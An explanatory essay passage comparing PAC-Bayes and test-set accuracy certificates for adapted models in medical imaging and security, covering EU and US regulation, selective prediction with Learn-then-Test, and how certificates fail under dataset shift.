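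Holding out 10% of Egida takes only 79 examples and leaves 713 for training. Lamb and colleagues call this a substantial share of a small dataset, but the loss seems small. A test set also lets the organisation use ordinary LoRA, whose error rate on Egida averaged about 10%. If a LoRA judge trained on the 713 examples made 8 errors on the other 79, the binomial tail limit on its error rate would be 17.5%, compared with certificates of between 36.0% and 39.5% for the compressed judges.

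The held-out examples can also help to choose the model. Lamb and colleagues compared nine adapter settings for one judge, choosing either by the PAC-Bayes certificate or by the error on a 10% held-out set. On Egida:

- the certificate favoured a judge with a test error of 20.4% and a certificate of 39.4%,
- the held-out set favoured one with a test error of 16.8% and a certificate of 56.8%.

They conclude that choosing by certificate gives tighter guarantees. But they computed both certificates with PAC-Bayes, although the held-out examples could certify the second judge directly. At the same error rate, the second judge would make about 13 errors on the 79 examples. Dividing the failure probability among the nine settings would give a Chernoff bound of about 32%. The more accurate judge would then also have the better guarantee.

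### Is a data-dependent prior a test set in disguise?

Lotfi et al. and García-Pérez et al. both object that using a data-dependent prior can amount to a more complicated version of a train–test split. García-Pérez et al. add that PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are generally much weaker than estimates from an ordinary split.

The layer-wise merged model for satellite images had a certificate of 48.3%, although its posterior hardly moved from the learned prior. If the engineer had kept the model learned from the first 50 images and found 11 errors on the other 50, which is about the same error rate, the binomial tail limit would have been 33.8%. Treating the second half as more training data added about 14 points to the limit and changed the model very little.

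*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives two differences between a certificate and a held-out bound. The posterior can learn from the second part of the sample, while a held-out set must not influence the model. A held-out bound also can't explain why a model generalises. Lamb and colleagues make a similar point about their judges, noting that two adapters with the same held-out error get the same held-out bound, even if one takes a thousand times as many bits to describe.

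The ability to keep learning is the only advantage that matters to a clinic, and it helps only if the posterior is considerably more accurate than the prior. If the prior gets 5 of the remaining 50 photographs wrong, the binomial tail limit on its error rate is 19.9%. A posterior that corrects all five errors has a PAC-Bayes certificate below 19.9% only if its divergence from the prior is less than about 5.4 nats.

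The engineer also has to decide how much of the sample to use for learning the prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tested this on six datasets and found that the best share may depend on the dataset. Alternatively, the two parts of the sample can swap roles, so that every example contributes to both learning and certification. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) uses a method by Zantedeschi and colleagues in which the engineer learns a set of classifiers and a prior from each part. A bound then covers any weighted combination of the two posteriors, provided the engineer measures the errors of each set on the other part.

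### Certifying a network trained on every example

After testing a model, an engineer may want to retrain it with the test examples included, but the test-set bound doesn't cover the retrained model. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with cross-fitting and unlabelled data.

They divide the labelled sample into five parts, and train one network on the whole sample and five more on four parts each. For each part, they use the network that didn't see it to build a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier labels a new image by a majority vote among the training images that the network represents most similarly in its last hidden layer. The certificate adds upper limits on three rates:

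- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the left-out part,
- how often it disagrees there with the network it came from,
- how often that network disagrees with the full network on unlabelled images.

If the full network is wrong, at least one of these must have happened, so its error is at most the sum. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 labelled images, the best certificate was 12.4% for a network with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 44.6% for a test error of 19.4%.

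The nearest-neighbour step is useful for diagnosis. In one experiment, Göring and colleagues trained networks to represent images of the same class as differently as possible. The networks still classified nearly all the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. But the certificate doesn't need this step. An engineer could test each network trained on part of the data directly on the rest, which replaces two limits with one. If such a network erred on about 5% of the left-out CIFAR-10 images, the certificate would fall from 12.4% to roughly 8%.

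Göring and colleagues also certify nearest-neighbour classifiers built on unmodified pretrained networks. They hold out 20% of the labelled images, so their certificate is an ordinary test-set bound. With the DINOv2 image model, the certified error is at most 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, the certified limits are about 5.5 points above the measured error, compared with about 2.2 on ImageNet. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the harder setting, but the smaller test set is enough to explain it, because the formula gives a gap of about that size with 2,000 test images instead of 10,000.

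None of these experiments is low-shot. With 100 labelled photographs, each part would contain 20, and the first two limits would be 42% each even with no errors or disagreements.

A simpler version could still help the clinic. Suppose a model trained on 50 photographs makes 3 errors on the other 50, which gives an upper limit of 14.8% on its error. The engineer retrains on all 100, and the two models disagree on 30 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs. The retrained model's error is then at most about 19%, with 90% confidence overall. As with *Bound to Disagree*, the limit rises even if retraining improves the model.

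### When to use which

For most fine-tuned models, a test set is the better choice once the clinic can spare a few dozen labelled examples. It works with any training method and with models the clinic can't inspect, and the calculation is simple enough for an outsider to repeat. The engineer must keep the test examples out of every earlier decision, or divide the failure probability among the models compared.

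A certificate from the training data is better when the engineer has only a few options to choose from. According to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, Langford proved that the Occam bound is the best possible for such choices without further information. At the same observed error rate, choosing among 20 merges on all 100 photographs gives the same Chernoff-type limit as choosing on 50 and testing on the other 50, and it lets the engineer use twice as many photographs to make the choice. With fewer than 20 merges, the limit is lower.

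Training-data certificates are also worth considering when accuracy falls sharply with each example withheld, as it did in the experiments by Foong and colleagues. The engineer can compute both the training-data and held-out limits at 97.5% confidence and deploy the model with the lower limit. This keeps the overall confidence at 95% and adds only 0.7 nats to each penalty.

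## Why are certificates proposed as a condition for using AI in medicine and security?

Several papers that compute certificates also argue that users in high-stakes fields need one before relying on a model. Kim and colleagues call certified performance on in-distribution data "the first of many requirements" for trusting AI in fields from medicine to security. Rezk and colleagues write that accuracy guarantees may be needed before deployment for ethical or legal reasons. According to Lamb and colleagues, the lack of formal guarantees for language-model judges limits confidence in using them for "safety-critical oversight".

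### The argument step by step

The reasoning is spread across the introductions of these papers. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Before relying on a model in a high-stakes setting, the user must know a minimum accuracy for it. Kim and colleagues want this figure so that experts in the field can judge whether the model is good enough.
2. Labels are scarce in these fields, so a large test set is often missing. Kim and colleagues assert this for medicine and security, and Lamb and colleagues for examples of unsafe content.
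3. A model that is not known to work on new data like its training data cannot be trusted on anything harder, such as patients at another hospital or inputs from an attacker. Kim and colleagues imply this when they call in-distribution generalisation the most fundamental requirement, ahead of fairness, explainability and robustness to attacks.
4. Therefore, a guarantee for in-distribution data must come first.

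It is hard to dispute that a model needs a minimum accuracy if it decides alone. If a specialist looks at every photograph anyway, a poor model mostly wastes the specialist's time, so the clinic could try it with a weaker guarantee or none.

The claim that labels are scarce is well supported for medical imaging. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies of adapted models and describes expert annotation as costly and medical datasets as often small and unbalanced. But the missing test set would not have to be very large. Kim and colleagues themselves write that a few hundred examples can make the uncertainty negligible. If a model makes 24 errors on 300 test photographs, an observed error rate of 8%, the binomial tail limit on its error rate is about 11%. A manufacturer that sells to hundreds of clinics can probably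 pay specialists to label 300 photographs, but a single clinic that adapts a model for its own use may not be able to.

There is less evidence for security than for medicine. Kim and colleagues support the claim for both fields with a single citation. A British doctoral centre for AI in defence and security funded their first author, but none of their experiments used medical or military data. Lamb and colleagues use two small and two large datasets of unsafe content, so labels are scarce for some tasks of this kind and plentiful for others.

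The premise that a model will face harder data in use than in its labelled examples is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose a hospital labels eye photographs of patients whom other doctors referred because their eyes were difficult to diagnose, then uses the model for routine screening. The model might misread 15% of the difficult eyes but only 4% of the routine ones, so a certificate based on the difficult cases would make it look worse than it is in use. The hospital could estimate the screening error rate directly by testing the model on 300 screening patients, and then wouldn't need a certificate for the referred patients.

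A model without a non-vacuous certificate can still generalise. Lamb and colleagues' ordinary LoRA judges had low error rates even though their certificates were vacuous.

### Three claims about guarantees

People can use the argument to defend three claims, which require different premises: that users in high-stakes settings need some guarantee of accuracy, that this guarantee must be a mathematical bound with a stated confidence, and that the bound must be computed from the training data.

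The first premise alone implies that some guarantee is needed, but does not specify its form. The guarantee could be a clinical trial, a period of supervised use or a long record of good results at similar clinics.

A stated confidence is needed because a sample may have been lucky, so the accuracy observed on it is not a minimum. If the observed accuracy is 92%, the binomial tail bound guarantees 86% with 100 test photographs but only 77% with 25. A stated confidence is therefore more important when labels are scarce. The lay summary of *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning* supports this need when it calls for a mathematical guarantee in medicine and law. A confidence limit from a test set is also a mathematical guarantee, and Lamb and colleagues accept that held-out data can provide one for a fixed model.

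Only the scarcity of labels supports the claim that the bound must come from the training data. The need for a minimum accuracy and the caution about harder data give the user no reason to care which examples produced the bound, as long as it is valid. The argument from scarcity also assumes that holding out examples would make the model too inaccurate, and that the bound from the training data would be lower than the one from a test set. Kim and colleagues argue for both assumptions, but the comparison with held-out testing showed that a test set often gives the lower bound once a clinic can spare a few dozen labels.

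### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure, confidence level or formula. It leaves the technical details to benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires the European Commission to encourage their development.

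*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, criticises the Act for not clearly defining any of these three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Other parts of the Act are more specific about evidence. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system. Together, these provisions require providers to give users an accuracy figure and come fairly close to requiring a stated confidence, but they don't require a generalisation bound. A provider could declare a certificate alongside its test results, but the certificate would probably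 not replace the independent test.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for the rest, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure,
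- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

A system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the political agreement of May 2026 keeps AI-enabled medical devices and diagnostic tests under the high-risk rules. Retinal software sold as a medical device would therefore have to meet Article 15 from August 2028 if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Commission can limit individual requirements where device law already provides equivalent protection.

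Technical standards will determine much of what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a quality management standard in October 2026 and were still developing the others. A future standard on accuracy could require a confidence limit and accept either a test set or a certificate as its source.

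Much of what researchers mean by "security" falls outside these rules. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. According to its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware detector at a power company would not be high-risk on that ground. The rules do cover many police and border-control systems.

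### Medical and military testing in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on test evidence. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The supporting study covered 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

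The FDA's rule for these retinal devices requires a confidence interval for every performance measure. A study that uses several images of the same patient must justify any assumption that they are independent. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025, which covers AI-enabled devices in general, recommends testing on data kept separate from the training data. Neither document requires or recommends a generalisation bound computed from training data. American regulation therefore already requires the second of the three claims, stated confidence, for retinal devices, and a test set is used to meet that requirement.

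The US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires rigorous verification and validation, as well as realistic operational testing. The weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Operational tests measure performance under these conditions directly, whereas a certificate computed from training data covers only conditions like those in the data.

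### Objections and replies

#### Medicines need only trial evidence

Regulators approve medicines that work in trials, even if nobody fully understands why they work, and no theorem bounds how often they fail. Demanding more from software may seem inconsistent.

A drug trial, however, is much like a test-set bound. Developers choose the drug and dose before the confirmatory trial begins, test them on new patients, and report the results with confidence intervals. The comparison therefore supports asking for a stated confidence but weakens the case for computing it from training data.

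A drug stays the same for years, whereas an engineer may adapt a model separately for each clinic and again after every change of camera. If each of 500 clinics ran a trial with 300 patients, every round of adaptation would need 150,000 labelled cases. Using the adaptation sample itself as evidence would require far fewer labelled cases, whether the engineer computes a certificate from all of it or holds out part for testing.

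Many adapted medical models have neither kind of evidence. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 had confirmed validation on independent external data, and only 10 reported evidence about calibration or uncertainty. These were research studies, not approved products, but they suggest that even an ordinary requirement for external testing would be hard to meet.

#### Nobody certifies a doctor's error rate

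Doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice, and hospitals let them work without a proven limit on how often they misdiagnose. A hospital that demanded such a limit only from software might reject a model that makes fewer mistakes than its own staff.

The examinations doctors take are a kind of held-out test, since candidates don't see the questions beforehand. Unlike a simple classifier, doctors can also recognise an unfamiliar case and ask a colleague. A weakness in a widely sold model affects patients at every clinic that uses it, rather than only one doctor's patients. These differences justify asking for more evidence about software, but they don't show that the evidence has to be a certificate. The hospital still needs to compare the model with the care patients would otherwise receive.

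#### A strict condition could delay useful systems

If a regulator required a certified error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, even a model fixed before testing would need to classify 299 labelled cases without error. A clinic with 100 photographs could not meet that condition, however good its model was. Its patients might then go without screening, which could harm more of them than an imperfect model would.

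Some critics consider the existing European rules too strict, although these require less than a certificate. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accuses the AI Act of making excessive demands on high-risk systems and describes the 2026 changes as mostly cosmetic. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, complains that its members' products did not get the exemption that industrial AI received. It had asked for a single route to compliance through existing medical device laws. The association has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the postponement shows that part of the problem is real. The amending regulation cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

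A supporter of certificates could reply that a numerical limit is easier to check than an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A regulator could also set the limit according to how much harm an error causes and how good the alternatives are.

A rule that accepted only training-data certificates could also push organisations towards less accurate models. For example, Lamb and colleagues' compressed judges might pass such a rule, while the more accurate LoRA judges would fail it. Accepting any valid confidence limit, including one from a test set, would avoid this problem.

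The clinic could also reduce the delay by using the model under supervision. Its specialists would continue to read every photograph and record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, so patients would receive the same care as before. If the engineer left the model unchanged during this period, the first 300 patients would provide the test set that the clinic lacked at the start.

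## Are present certificates strong enough for medical and security decisions?

The 299 cases needed to certify an error rate of 1% are enough only if the model makes no mistakes on them. The table also covers other error rates and gives the number of independent test cases needed if the model makes one or two errors, calculated from the binomial tail bound at 95% confidence.

| Error limit to certify | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
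|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing such a test, because it must get all 299 cases right. Certificates computed from training data need more examples. With no training errors, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 597 examples after a choice among 20 merges, 1,284 after a choice among STEEL's 20,000 adapters, and about 7,000 with an 80-bit adapter.

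Most of the certificates that Kim and colleagues and Rezk and colleagues obtained from 100 or fewer examples give upper limits on the error rate of between 30% and 80%. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), five clinicians endorsed much lower reference limits of 1%, 2% and 5%. Those limits apply to the share of severe cases for which a system recommends a harmful action, not to the overall error rate.

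### Why overall error is often the wrong quantity

Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients have the disease, and a test set of 200 patients includes 10 who are ill. A rule that calls everyone healthy makes 10 errors on this set. The binomial tail bound then certifies that the rule's error rate is at most about 8%, and almost all low-shot certificates are higher than that.

A bound on the overall error rate usefully limits missed disease only if it is very low. If 5% of patients are ill, for example, an overall error rate of at most 0.5% means the model misses at most a tenth of them.

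The clinic would do better to certify sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the model detects, separately from specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. Only the 10 ill patients count towards sensitivity. If the model detects all 10, the certified sensitivity is $0.05^{1/10}$, or about 74%. If it misses one, the figure falls to 61%. Choosing the model on the same patients weakens the guarantee much further. If an adapter picked from STEEL's list of 20,000 detected all 10, its certified sensitivity would be only 27.5%.

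To be certified at a sensitivity of 95%, the model has to detect 59 ill patients without a miss. The clinic would need to label about 1,180 consecutive patients to find that many. It could collect them faster by taking confirmed cases from its records, but these would have to resemble the ill patients who come for screening. If most of them had advanced disease, the test would overestimate the model's sensitivity.

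The same problem is worse for detectors of rare attacks. Suppose one in 10,000 events on a computer network is an attack. A detector that never raises an alarm makes one error on a typical sample of 10,000 events, so its certified error limit is 0.05%. Even a detector that catches the one attack in the sample has a certified detection rate of only 5%.

Harmless events are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is easy to certify, but it has to be very low. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompts that try to get around a language model's safeguards. It uses false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, and treats 1% as closer to real deployment. On a network with a million events a day, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, or about 100 for every real attack. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, cites a median of 20 to 30 alerts handled per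 analyst per hour, so checking the false alarms would take 330 to 500 hours of work a day.

The remedy is again to sample the two classes separately. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for language models that screen prompts, using one sample of malicious prompts and one of harmless ones. It computes a binomial bound on the share of attacks that the model misses.

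### Certifying only the answers a system accepts

A system can accept its most confident answers and send the rest to a person, in which case the error rate among the accepted answers matters most. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method that can certify this rate. The engineer leaves the model unchanged and uses fresh labelled examples to set a confidence threshold.

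1. The engineer fixes a tolerance, such as a 20% error rate, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, the engineer counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then computes the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 20%.
3. A threshold passes if this chance is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of candidates.
4. The engineer normally uses the most permissive threshold that passes. If none passes, there is no certificate.

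With probability at least $1-\delta$, every passing threshold keeps the true error rate within the tolerance, so the engineer may choose among them by any rule. The certified coverage is the share of cases the system accepts at the chosen threshold.

With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 35 answers, all correct, to pass at a 20% tolerance. If it makes no errors, it needs 73 accepted answers at 10% and 149 at 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, in which the engineer tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full $\delta$, which lowers these requirements to 14, 29 and 59.

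### Medical questions about images

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, used Learn-then-Test to find out how many answers a hospital could accept without review. They tested five general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on three sets of medical questions:

- SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, and the models answered 60.9% of them correctly on average.
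- GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than 40 clinical tasks, with an average accuracy of 47.2%.
- PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images, with an average accuracy of 39.5%.

Half of each set served as the hospital's labelled questions and the other half as a test set. A language model graded the answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers, but no clinician checked the grades.

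The researchers compared nine ways of estimating confidence. Some use the probabilities of the words in the answer, and others ask the model whether it is right. Four are probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. The researchers had trained the probes on questions about everyday photographs.

A hospital can use all its labels to set the threshold, or use half to retrain a probe on medical questions and the other half to set the threshold. The table compares the two options for a probe called BICR, at a 20% tolerance, and also includes the best-performing word-probability method. All figures are pooled, meaning one threshold applies to the answers of all five models.

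| Question set | Labelled questions | Word probabilities, threshold only | BICR, threshold only | BICR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 11.3% | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |

Pooling understates what a hospital with one good model could achieve, because the five models' accuracies range from 31% to 72%. The most accurate model on SLAKE, InternVL3.5-14B, had a certified coverage of 70.0% with the retrained probe. Out of 1,000 answers, the hospital could accept about 700 and review the other 300, but up to 140 of the accepted answers could be wrong. The least accurate model had no certificate on SLAKE.

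Retraining can reduce certified coverage when labels are scarce. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, certified coverage for Qwen3-VL-8B was 48.7% when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but 5.1% when half were used for retraining. With 100 labels, only one of ten combinations of model and probe gave any certificate on SLAKE, and only for some random draws of the labels. The method therefore needs more data than the low-shot certificates from merging or STEEL, although it gives a lower error limit on the answers it accepts.

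#### Stricter tolerances

At a 10% tolerance, neither way of using the labels produced a pooled certificate. Using a quarter of the labels for retraining and three quarters for the threshold produced a pooled certificate in only one of five draws. Some individual models did better, with certified coverage of up to 26.9% on SLAKE. At a 5% tolerance, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no certificate in any of 462 combinations.

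Their procedure makes this somewhat harder than necessary. At a 5% tolerance, their bound for individual models requires 168 correct answers without an error. The exact binomial bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for right-or-wrong answers requires 149, and fixed sequence testing would require 59. A tighter procedure might certify a few answers at 5% if the models' most confident answers are accurate enough.

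#### Thresholds without a certificate

Certified thresholds gave more than 20% errors on the test questions in 1 of 20 cases, where the error rate was 20.9%. Without a certificate, a hospital could pick the most permissive threshold with at most 20% errors on its own labelled questions, but such thresholds exceeded 20% errors on the test questions in 14 of 36 cases. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 cases, and in the worst of them 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

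*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports similar results from simulations with 200 labelled examples. Thresholds without a certificate exceeded the error limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

#### Answers that are not independent

All five models answered the same questions, and they tend to get the same ones wrong. Treating every answer as independent raised the pooled coverage for BICR on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, before any retraining, but the resulting threshold was too permissive. Its error rate on the test questions, averaged over questions, was 20.9%, compared with 9.1% for the threshold that treated each question as one unit.

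SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image, and the same 180 images appear in both halves of the data. The main certificates therefore cover new questions about old images, but a hospital needs them to cover new patients. If each image counts as one unit, retraining raises pooled coverage from 0.0% to 30.6%, instead of from 6.8% to 37.6%.

#### Which answers the system accepts

The accepted answers are often the less important ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted the question types into three levels of possible harm, using levels that a language model drafted and they reviewed. On SLAKE, the highest level made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those BICR would accept at a 20% error rate. The models were right on 79.3% of questions at the lowest level and 43.3% at the highest. A system can therefore stay within its error limit largely by answering easy questions and leaving the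 important ones to the specialist. That may still save time, but the 20% limit doesn't apply to the important questions on their own.

### Missed cancers and disputed operations

Li and Yu directly certify the rate of harmful recommendations. Their system starts from a trained image classifier and recommends an action. Routine follow-up for a patient with melanoma, for example, is a harmful recommendation. They tested many versions of the decision rule on labelled cases and divided the allowed failure probability among all the tests.

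| Images | Severe cases available | Certified at 5%? | Severe cases needed for 1%, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | Yes | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | Yes | 1,015 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | No | 918 |

None of the three systems had a certified limit as low as 2%. The retinal system made no harmful recommendation in 65 severe cases, but its certified limit was 13.2% because the researchers had divided the failure probability among about 500 tests. If they had chosen one rule beforehand and tested nothing else, the limit would have been 4.5%. An engineer with so few severe cases should therefore choose one or two decision rules before looking at the cases.

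The skin-lesion certificate covers melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer, together. For squamous-cell carcinoma alone, there were no errors in 42 cases, but the upper limit on the error rate was still 21.6%. The combined result could therefore hide a high error rate for that cancer.

A system can also easily achieve a low rate of harmful recommendations by recommending urgent care for everyone. When Li and Yu added a referral option to the chest X-ray system and set its penalty low enough, the selected rule referred every patient. The retinal system listed an average of 4.4 of the five possible disease grades for each photograph, which gives a doctor very little information.

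*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies an automatic check for gallbladder removal. Before closing off any structure with clips, the surgeon must expose the anatomy clearly enough to avoid injuring the bile duct. The check analyses video of the operation and either confirms that the view is adequate or prompts the surgeon to verify it. Three experts rated each video, and the majority rating became its label.

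The standard way of setting the threshold limits false confirmations to 10% on average. On the test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 that one expert considered adequate and the other two did not. Xiang and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to limit false confirmations in this disputed group as well, which reduced the number to 2. But the share of adequate videos that the check confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

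About half of all confirmations on the test videos were still wrong. Inadequate videos outnumbered adequate ones by more than two to one in the training data, so confirming even a small percentage of inadequate videos can produce as many false confirmations as correct ones. A surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know how often confirmations are right, and can't work that out from a limit on the false-confirmation rate alone.

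### Security alerts

Li applied a related method to intrusion alerts. Language models sorted the alerts into four types of attack and left uncertain ones to an analyst. The risk was the share of all alerts that the system handled by itself and got wrong. Across three datasets, six language models and four target levels, the measured risk was at or below the target in 90.3% of configurations. On average, the system handled 83.4% of alerts correctly by itself.

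These results are more favourable than the medical ones, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average risk over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, so the risk for any one sample can exceed the target. The alerts were also all attacks, so the risk covers attacks given the wrong type, not attacks that the system mistakes for normal traffic.

Li also points out that a system can meet such a limit by leaving every alert to the analyst. The risk is the product of two rates,

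$$\text{risk}=\text{share of alerts handled}\times\text{error rate among those handled}.$$

With a 5% limit on risk, a system that handles 5% of alerts could get every one of them wrong. Li therefore also requires the system to handle a minimum share of alerts. If the system handles at least half of the alerts and its risk is at most 5%, then at most 10% of the alerts it handles are wrong. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) combines both requirements in a single certificate.

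*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) certifies only robustness to small changes in a file's features, not an error rate. The certificates for Lamb and colleagues' safety judges bound the error rate, but that rate combines missed harmful content and false alarms.

### Where present certificates could suffice

Present certificates could be enough for triage in which a person still reviews every case. Suppose a clinic uses a model with a certified sensitivity of 74% to decide whose photographs specialists read first. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, the model could put up to about 13 of the 50 in the low-priority group. If specialists read that group a few days later, these patients get a late diagnosis, which is acceptable for a slowly progressing disease, but they get no diagnosis if nobody reads it.

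Accepting a model's answers without review is reasonable where a 20% error rate does little harm. A hospital could use it to label old scans by body part so that doctors can search them, and a security team could use it to send reports of known attacks to the group that usually handles them. In both cases, whoever receives a wrong result can notice and correct it.

The low-shot certificates are far too weak for a model that sends patients home or dismisses alerts by itself. Certifying that a model misses at most 1% of ill patients would require it to detect all of 299 ill patients, and finding that many would take about 6,000 consecutive patients at the clinic. A group of hospitals could collect that many, and a few hundred severe cases were enough for the 5% certificates for chest X-rays and skin lesions.

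Human review helps only if the reviewers notice the model's errors. Xiang and colleagues identify automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, as the main human risk of automatic confirmation. A certificate for the model alone doesn't account for this, so the clinic would also have to measure how often its specialists miss disease when they can see the model's answer.

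## When does a certificate stop applying?

Suppose the clinic has a certificate that its model errs on at most 20% of photographs, and a year later it buys a new camera. The proof covered photographs from the old camera, so the error rate on new patients may now exceed 20%. A test-set bound would fail too, because it relies on a sample that resembles future cases. Training-data certificates share nearly all of their assumptions with held-out testing, except mainly those about what the model may have seen before.

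### New hospitals and new years

Hospitals differ in how common a disease is, which patients other doctors refer to them, and which scanners and record systems they use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, calls the resulting loss of model performance an expected consequence of dataset shift.

The best-known case is a model sold by the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by 2021. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured 0.63 on 27,697 other patients. Epic's second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems, but results still varied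 so much that *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* advises each institution to check the model locally.

Part of the first version's shortfall came from the labels. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the university's researchers considered imprecise. A certificate only bounds how often the model disagrees with labels like those in the sample. A hospital that defines the disease differently needs a new certificate, even if its patients are the same.

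No standard correction for a change of hospital would work. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at new hospitals, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140.

A skin-lesion classifier gives a more direct comparison, because certificates limit error rates. *NeuroPlast* trained it on images from Vienna and applied it unchanged to images from Barcelona. Its error rate rose from 18.3% to 34.8%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. If an engineer had found 55 errors on 300 Vienna test images, the binomial tail limit would have been about 22%. That limit would be correct in Vienna, but the error rate in Barcelona was almost 13 points above it.

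This is an argument for methods that need few labels. A clinic in Barcelona could adapt the model on 100 of its own images and certify it on the same images, so the difference between the cities would no longer matter. Local data can also improve the model. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and rose to 0.74 after fine-tuning there.

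A local certificate can still go out of date, and in security this can happen quickly. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Test apps from | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (held-out months) | 1.7% | 2.7% |
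| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

If half the apps are malware, the overall error rate rises from about 2% to 26% and then 33%. With 10,000 test apps from the first period, Hoeffding's inequality would have given an upper limit of about 3.4% on the error rate.

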